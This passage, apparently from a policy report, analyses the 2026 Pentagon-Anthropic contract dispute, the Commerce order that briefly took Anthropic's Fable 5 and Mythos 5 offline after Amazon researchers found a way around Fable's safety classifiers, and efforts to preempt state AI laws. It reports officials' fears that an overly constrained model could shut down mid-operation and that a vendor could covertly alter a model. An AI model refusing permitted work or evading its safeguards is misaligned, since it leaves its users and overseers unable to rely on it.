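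Usage is a better guide to how much the Pentagon depended on its AI suppliers. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a service that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work, beginning with Google's Gemini. More than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months, and losing Gemini in that period would have disrupted much of their office work. On classified networks, the military used Anthropic's Claude, which it got through the software company Palantir. DefenseScoop reports that none of the other original GenAI.mil partners had a model in the department's classified workflows at the time. So at the start of 2026, Anthropic, which had no cloud business, was the AI supplier the Pentagon would have found hardest to replace on its most sensitive work.

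### The two uses Anthropic excluded

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. Most of its facts are undisputed. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these exclusions and could not see what the military asked the model to do.

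Officials accepted these terms for about two years. During that time, a Pentagon security agency granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

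Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them. He objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because it was not yet reliable enough to do the job safely, and mistakes could be grave.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument, which was that elected officials and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a commander cannot stop mid-operation to consult a software license. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the military could easily have heard it as having to ask a supplier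 for permission. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's.

### From a lost contract to a blacklist

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If talks failed and the Pentagon switched, Anthropic would lose a contract worth at most $100 million a year, which it could afford. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He then threatened Anthropic with more than the loss of the contract. If it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest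 of national defense, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that OpenAI secured its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the collapse.

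Hegseth's announcement was especially dangerous to a stand-alone lab such as Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had followed the announcement literally, Anthropic would have lost most of the machines that run Claude. Google could not have lost its computing power this way because it owns its data centers.

The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was narrower. It excluded the company from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. In a four-page memo justifying it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also complained that the company had used the negotiations for public relations and had questioned the use of Claude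 in an operation. Yet on the morning of March 4, after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The commercial damage went well beyond the canceled contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It gave that estimate while asking a court for relief, so the figure may be high, but even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most the Pentagon contract could pay in a year.

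### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under each law to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on March 9, and it has so far won one and lost the other.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on defense purchasing | Section 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security act |
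| Emergency request | Granted March 26 | Denied April 8 |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Still undecided | Government's appeal of the March order | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box AI model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government's remaining security argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic in particular, which might build its moral views into a model before delivering it.

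The appeals court in Washington gave the same concern much more weight. In April, when it refused to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, as the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

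The majority's argument for deference is stronger than its treatment of the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao focusing on the unpredictability of AI at the May hearing, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". That description also fits Gemini and GPT, which the Pentagon was then installing on its classified networks.

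On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the legally required notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not acted by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

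For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, and Lin's ruling also blocks Trump's government-wide order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude to their other customers. The narrower formal designation already allowed this in March, and the San Francisco court removed most of the remaining legal risk within weeks. This episode fits Culpepper and Thelen's expectation that platform power counts for less in court, since a judge protected Anthropic and its suppliers' users played no part.

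### Eight agreements and Google's terms

In May the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreements cover networks for secret material and networks for the most sensitive information the department holds. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on those networks. Michael told CNBC that the department had deliberately signed up open-model developers, closed-model developers and infrastructure companies.

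The announcement describes the purpose of all eight agreements as "lawful operational use". This wording adds no new limits on the military, and it does not settle Amodei's objection that the law itself permits too much surveillance.

Google's terms appear to be no stricter than anyone else's. Hegseth's January order required every AI contract to permit any lawful use, and he told Anthropic in February that the other vendors would never hold a veto over the department, so it is very unlikely that Google kept one. Its contract could still state that neither side intends Gemini to be used for mass surveillance or for weapons without human control. But that statement would only express an expectation if the contract also permits any lawful use, and Google could not rely on it to stop an operation that government lawyers had approved.

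OpenAI's agreement is the most useful comparison, because OpenAI is also a stand-alone lab. It published an account of its terms, and the two sides reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just replaced his company. Integrated companies have assets that OpenAI lacks, such as a cloud, a chip business or a satellite network, but none has publicly obtained a stronger limit.

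### Why the larger companies did not hold out

The suppliers may never have wanted limits. In 2018 Google chose not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after its employees objected. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Some of its employees still object. Nolan counts nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI who signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had excluded. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that groups representing workers at Amazon and Microsoft made similar appeals. The companies signed with the Pentagon despite these appeals.

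The other possibility is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had more to lose. The cloud contract alone is too small a share of their revenue to explain much. But a ban like the one Hegseth announced would cost them far more than the Pentagon's business, because they would also lose the many military suppliers that are their ordinary customers.

The order of events favors the first explanation. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns at the same meeting where he first threatened to designate anyone, so fear of that threat cannot explain why they had kept quiet until then. However, Hegseth had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look isolated, and a company with many government contracts might avoid a quarrel even without a specific threat. By May, when the eight agreements came out, every supplier had also seen what happened to Anthropic after it refused.

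The Pentagon also probably could not have carried out the same threat against Amazon or Microsoft. It gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and had moved most of the classified work to other suppliers by September. Replacing a model is fairly easy when several others can do the same job, but moving the databases and software that run on a cloud takes much longer. If it blacklisted Microsoft, the Pentagon would also have to decide what to do about Windows. An integrated company that refused the clause would probably have had a better chance than Anthropic of escaping punishment, but none publicly refused it.

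### Microsoft's brief

On March 10, the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft asked the San Francisco court to let it file a brief supporting a temporary pause in the designation. Microsoft (2026) makes mostly practical arguments. Microsoft had built Claude into products it sells to the military. The Pentagon had allowed itself six months to stop using Claude but gave its contractors no such period, so they would have to start finding and replacing it at once. Microsoft warned of the cost of redesigning products and of delays to Pentagon technology contracts. It also noted that the government had publicly used a related power only once, against a foreign company. Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* identifies that company as Swiss-based Acronis. It also reports that Microsoft cited OpenAI's agreement as proof that the two sides could still reach a deal.

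Microsoft also had a financial stake in Anthropic. In November 2025 it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud. That commitment is more than three times the ceiling of the military cloud contract that Microsoft shares with three competitors, so on revenue alone Microsoft had more reason to side with Anthropic than with the Pentagon.

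Microsoft's brief supported Anthropic's limit on domestic mass surveillance but not its full exclusion of lethal autonomous warfare, although news coverage, including an Associated Press story in Newsday, presented it as support for both. On weapons, Microsoft wrote that AI should not put the country where "autonomous machines could independently start a war". That much narrower limit would not rule out a drone that picks its own targets in a war already under way. Microsoft also did not ask the court to make the Pentagon accept either of Anthropic's limits. Less than two months later, it was among the eight companies that had agreed to lawful operational use.

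The brief is nevertheless the best evidence in this dispute that a broad business can give a company the confidence to oppose the government. Microsoft publicly opposed one of its largest customers, and the Pentagon still gave it a place on the classified networks. Its opposition was limited and polite, and it kept supplying the military throughout.

### Who filed in their own names

Of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple, only Microsoft filed a brief in its own name supporting the emergency request in the San Francisco case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* reproduces the docket for the first week of that case, including March 13, the deadline for such outside briefs. Employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in their personal capacities. In the Washington case, none of the four companies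 filed in its own name through late August. Reports at the time sometimes described "Big Tech" as backing Anthropic in court, which blurs the difference between a company and its trade association.

The first week's docket does not cover the later stage of the San Francisco case. The Clearinghouse's summary mentions briefs that unnamed private companies filed in the summer, so one of the three could have joined then.

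Before the lawsuits, trade groups representing Google and Apple urged Trump to reconsider the supply-chain risk label on Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council later filed in both courts. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the other three groups, told the Washington court that contractors were trying to work out from social media posts whether they had to rebuild their products. Crowell & Moring, the law firm that wrote this brief, also represented Microsoft. Chamber of Progress joined a free-speech brief, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic lawsuit gains Big Tech support in AI dispute*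 lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia among its funders.

Google and Amazon had strong reasons to want Anthropic to win. Anthropic's disclosure to the San Francisco court names both as affiliates. They left the argument to trade groups, which let them protect that interest without putting their names on a filing against Hegseth. This looks like caution by companies with a lot of government business, though Microsoft had just as much and filed anyway.

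### Hostility to Anthropic as a rival explanation

All of this might have less to do with company structure than with the administration's dislike of Anthropic, whose chief executive had long argued for AI regulation and had not supported Trump. There is good evidence for this. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. She also drew on the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If that was the real worry, accepting the clause on February 27 would not have saved the company.

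The Washington majority viewed the same events as an ordinary security judgment, and the government told Lin that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described a split within the administration over the company in early September. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos.

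The hostility explains the punishment better than it explains the lost contract. Hegseth's order applied to every supplier, so even a company on excellent terms with the White House would have had to accept the clause or lose the work. OpenAI accepted and stayed. A supplier that refused would normally have lost the contract, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to end it. Blacklisting Anthropic and threatening its other customers went far beyond that, and the personal quarrel seems to have mattered a great deal in those actions.

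Company structure mattered less. Integrated companies and two stand-alone developers, OpenAI and Reflection, all signed, but structure affected how much the government could harm a company that refused. Anthropic depended on military contractors for its computing and had no other business that the Pentagon would miss, so Hegseth could threaten its survival and leave the military with only about six months' work to replace a model.

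## Amazon's warning and the shutdown of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, while its lawsuits against the Pentagon were still undecided, Anthropic took its two most powerful models offline worldwide to comply with a Commerce Department order. One returned to a limited group of American users after two weeks, and the other stayed offline for 19 days. The order followed a warning from Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors, rents it computing power and develops competing models. If an integrated company can get another developer's product pulled with a phone call, its range of businesses gives it a form of power that played no part in the Pentagon dispute.

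### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending software against attack. Fable 5 was the public version, with automated filters called classifiers that block requests for help with potentially harmful hacking. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and heard no objection.

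Researchers at Amazon tested Fable, found a way around some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the weakness to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon.

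Accounts of what happened on Friday conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no reason beyond a "national security threat". Herrera and Nolan describe a somewhat softer demand, that Anthropic either fix the weakness or remove the models. Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

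The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees, so it shut the models off for everyone, including the American users the letter did not restrict. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union had received an offer of access to Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, and then lost it.

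### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials thought the bypass gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its defenses. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said fixing the problem or pausing access would have prevented the order.

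This worry was reasonable, because Anthropic had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and Fable's safeguards were what kept the public from accessing one. If the company was wrong about the safeguards, millions of people already had access to such a model.

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic over who was using Mythos. The company had released an earlier version in April through Project Glasswing, a program that let selected organizations find and fix security flaws in their own software. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarize, Anthropic later gave officials a list of 111 organizations that would get access, and the officials approved it. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source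 close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. Even before Fable's release, the National Security Agency was pressing the administration for emergency export controls.

Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had found a narrow weakness that gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same security holes. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

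Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the source for most of this evidence, and it showed Moussouris the report. But misstating the result would have been risky, because Anthropic reviewed the finding with Amazon and the government. Anthropic seems to have been right on the technical question. The government's better argument was about caution, since officials had one day to decide whether a small weakness was a sign of larger ones.

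### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine license applications, but Kessler said these letters do not need their approval (S&P Global, 2026).

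Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The legal powers behind it were not designed for public AI services whose users only send requests and receive answers. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech, which raises a First Amendment problem. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

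These doubts gave Anthropic very little leverage. It could not easily wait for a court to rule, because its best products were offline and Lutnick's letter warned of criminal penalties for disobeying. The company was also preparing to go public, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation in March, the San Francisco court took 17 days to grant emergency relief. A lawsuit in June might have taken about as long as the negotiations did, with no guarantee of winning.

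An integrated company such as Alphabet could have waited more easily, because it would still have had advertising and cloud revenue if it had withdrawn its best model for three weeks. But an order covering foreign employees would have disrupted its research too.

### The terms of the return

Amodei spent the weekend after the order trying to persuade officials to reverse it, and senior technical staff were meeting them in Washington by Sunday. The talks stalled on Tuesday. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

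Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a real cost for a company whose customers include many programmers. Anthropic made four further commitments:

- It will give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
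- It will quickly report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with officials and other companies on a common voluntary standard.

Anthropic conceded less to get its models back than Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) suggests. The report describes a formal relationship with the government as the condition for their return, which is partly true. But Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it describes its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. On June 10, two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes. Giving the government something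 Anthropic had already recommended was not much of a concession. Anthropic did not get the transparent statutory process it wanted for any future decision to block a model.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a shared method for judging bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. If officials adopt the method, three integrated companies will have helped decide which future warnings count as serious.

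### OpenAI's limited launch

The administration also wanted limits on OpenAI's next model, but asked for them before the launch. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman discussed the release with Lutnick on June 24.

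Two days later OpenAI gave about 20 organizations access. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI proposed names and the government responded to them. The company called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default". Altman told employees he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI is a stand-alone lab like Anthropic, so company structure cannot explain why it got a request when Anthropic got an order. Timing explains part of the difference, because a model is much easier to limit before customers have it. OpenAI had also been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown, and by late June it knew what could happen if it refused. Better relations with the White House may also have helped, since Altman sat beside President Trump at the G7 summit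 in the week after the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Such a system leaves a lot of room for favoritism, even if officials had good reasons for treating the two labs differently.

### Google's later releases

Google faced no known restriction in June, but it had no new flagship model to restrict. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for that month. eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target* cites a Bloomberg report that Google was spending more time on the model's programming skills, and quotes a company spokesperson saying it was "productively engaged" with the government on testing. Info-Tech noted at the time that Google's available models had probably not reached the level that attracted official attention. Comparing Google with Anthropic in June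 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a cloud business and a search engine protect a company from restriction.

Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out. The better test came on September 30, when Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which it described as ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Google released it only to selected cybersecurity partners and took part in the government's voluntary pre-release process (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* compares this cautious release with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, and notes that Pichai and Amodei had been at the White House the day before to sign a voluntary accord on policing the risks of their own systems. Google gave no date for a public release, but it released Argon to developers and businesses worldwide on October 13.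 On October 28, it announced that cybersecurity partners would also get first access to its next flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*).

| Model | First users | Government's part | Effect on general access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | The public, June 9 | Export-control order three days after launch | Offline for 19 days |
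| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | About 20 organizations, June 26 | Request before launch | OpenAI expected a delay of about two weeks |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cybersecurity partners, September 30 | Voluntary early access | Paying customers waited 13 days |

Google's breadth did not exempt it from review. It accepted roughly the sequence that officials had requested from OpenAI, giving the government and a small group of partners access before a wider release. The process went more smoothly than Anthropic's, but by September the August framework was in place and Google had had three months' warning of what officials might do. Google also had its own reasons to start small. In July it had limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized security model, to government agencies and trusted partners to reduce the risk of misuse, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an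 AI Model for Cybersecurity* (2026).

The treatment of trusted partners offers a more suggestive comparison. Anthropic damaged its relations with security officials by adding about 50 organizations to an approved list. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google extended its own partner program to hundreds more organizations on the day of Argon's wider release, and vetted defenders in the program get a version without the usual limits on hacking tasks. No government objection to that expansion is known. Officials may have trusted Google more, or Google may have cleared its list with them beforehand. The closest comparison would be an outside company reporting a weakness in Gemini to a cabinet secretary, but no such case is publicly known.

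### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon had more ties to Anthropic than an ordinary competitor or customer would. It had invested at least $13 billion since 2023 and was among the first Glasswing partners. A shutdown would affect Amazon's businesses in different ways.

| Amazon's role | Likely effect of a shutdown on Amazon |
|---|---|
| Investor in Anthropic | A loss, if the order reduced the value of its stake |
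| Supplier of cloud computing and chips | A loss, if Anthropic needed less computing |
| Reseller of Fable through its Bedrock service | Lost sales while the model was offline |
| Developer of the Nova models | A gain, if customers switched to Nova |
| Government contractor | Some goodwill for reporting a security risk |

The first three effects are probably much larger than the fourth. A customer who lost Fable could have moved to a model from OpenAI or Google, or to an older version of Claude, so Amazon could not be sure that Nova would benefit. The value to Amazon of the government's goodwill is harder to estimate.

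### Access to the Treasury secretary

Amazon's access is well documented. Jassy took a technical finding to the White House and then to the Treasury secretary within a day. He could do so partly because other Amazon business with the White House had already put him on a call with officials that Thursday. The more subjects a company deals with the government on, the more chances it has to raise a concern this way.

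Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Arab News, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Without knowing who the other callers were, it is impossible to say whether integrated companies had an advantage over the rest. Anthropic's Amodei also spoke to senior officials that Friday, but this did not change the decision.

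Amazon also had informational power, meaning that it knew something officials did not and they had reason to believe the company. Fable was on public sale, so any competent security team could have looked for the same weakness. But officials might have dismissed a complaint from OpenAI as an attempt to hurt a competitor. Amazon's warning appeared to go against its own financial interest, and the company has long experience of protecting government data. Its range of businesses probably made officials more likely both to listen to Amazon and to believe it, although those already suspicious of Anthropic may have needed little convincing.

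### Whether the warning caused the order

Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he cited CAISI. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. The NSA's earlier push for export controls supports part of his account, because it shows that some officials wanted to act before Amazon had found anything.

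Amazon's warning most likely gave officials who already wanted controls an immediate reason to impose them. The government had known about the release in advance and let it go ahead, then demanded a withdrawal the day after Jassy's calls. Anthropic says the order came after officials learned of Amazon's report, and CyberScoop also says that report is what alarmed them. If CAISI's researchers thought as well of the original safeguards as Anthropic says, their evaluation is an unlikely reason for an emergency order. The other callers might have had the same effect a little later, so the order probably did not depend on Jassy alone.

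### Whether Amazon wanted a shutdown

The suspicion that Amazon meant to hurt a competitor rests on its interest in Nova and on Jassy's decision to take the problem to political officials after Amazon had told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. If so, he could have guessed that officials would react more strongly to a weakness in Claude than to one in another company's model.

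Several details suggest otherwise. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. Jassy reportedly raised it on a call arranged for another purpose, went to Bessent because officials encouraged him to, and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Amazon said publicly that governments often seek its "counsel on potential security risks", so officials may have asked for its views in this case, though the statement does not confirm it. After the order, Amazon stayed out of the negotiations but helped review the evidence.

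The innocent explanation comes mostly from Amazon and people close to it, who have an incentive to present the company favorably. But the financial evidence independently supports it, since Amazon stood to lose a great deal if Anthropic's planned share sale failed. Jassy may have wanted Anthropic to fix the weakness, or wanted officials to pay more attention to all such models, without expecting them to ban this one. The public record shows that he could get a security warning to a cabinet secretary within a day, and it strongly suggests that the warning helped bring about the order. It contains no good evidence that Amazon asked for a shutdown or used its access to weaken a rival.

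## The attempt to override state AI laws

Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so most American rules specific to AI come from the states. AI companies prefer a single federal rule. From mid-2025, the industry and the Trump administration sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, through a tax bill, a defense bill, an executive order and several bills written for the purpose. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws.

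In the disputes over Pentagon contracts and Anthropic's models, one cabinet secretary could act alone. Preemption needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, and its opponents only have to block it at one of these steps. If talks fail, state laws stay in force, so the states start with a strong fallback. The companies' fallback gets worse whenever another state legislature passes an AI law.

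### The case for one rule and the states' reply

A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state, so a strict rule in one state can change the product everywhere. Differing definitions and deadlines also add legal work, which burdens small firms most. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that Fred Humphries, who runs Microsoft's US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". The argument against differing state laws is stronger for rules on how developers build models than for rules on how people use them, because a developer can't train fifty versions of a model, while a hospital can follow its own state's law on AI diagnosis.

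In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue, because Wagener expects businesses to adopt AI faster under a single rule, become more productive and pay more tax. The assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. If state laws slowed adoption only half as much as Wagener assumes, roughly half of the $561 billion would disappear. The estimate covers only the federal budget, so it doesn't measure any harm the state laws prevent.

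Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Those totals exaggerate the present burden. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that most state AI laws place no mandates on developers and instead do things like set up study committees or offer curriculum guidelines. It also finds that legislatures are turning to more substantive rules each session. Even a single federal law may contain conflicting requirements. In a letter to senators, CCIA (2026) complained that one federal chatbot bill would require companies to delete a user's data as soon as the user closes an account and also to keep it available for 90 days.

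States object that Congress would remove their protections without adequately replacing them. More than 40 attorneys general from both parties made this argument in May 2026 about a House package on child safety. They wrote that many states had already passed laws on the same harms, and that the package expressly disclaimed any duty of care toward children (Hawaii Attorney General, 2026). States also have local interests to defend. Tennessee, home of the country music industry, has a law protecting musicians from unauthorized AI imitations.

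### From the tax bill to the White House framework

| Date | Vehicle | What it would have done to state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Tax bill | Blocked enforcement of AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Defense bill | Halted state AI rules, on terms still in dispute | Negotiators left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenged them in court and withheld some broadband money | Deterred some legislators |
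| March 2026 | White House framework | Asked Congress to override laws on developer liability and other subjects | No consensus in Congress |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Overrode laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors introduced a new bill in July |
| June 2026 | Child safety bargain | Overrode laws on the subjects in the package | Child safety bills advanced without it |
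| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Barred new state duties on catastrophic risk | Sponsor proposed letting stricter laws survive |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Overrode state AI laws, with details unpublished | Still under negotiation in mid-September |

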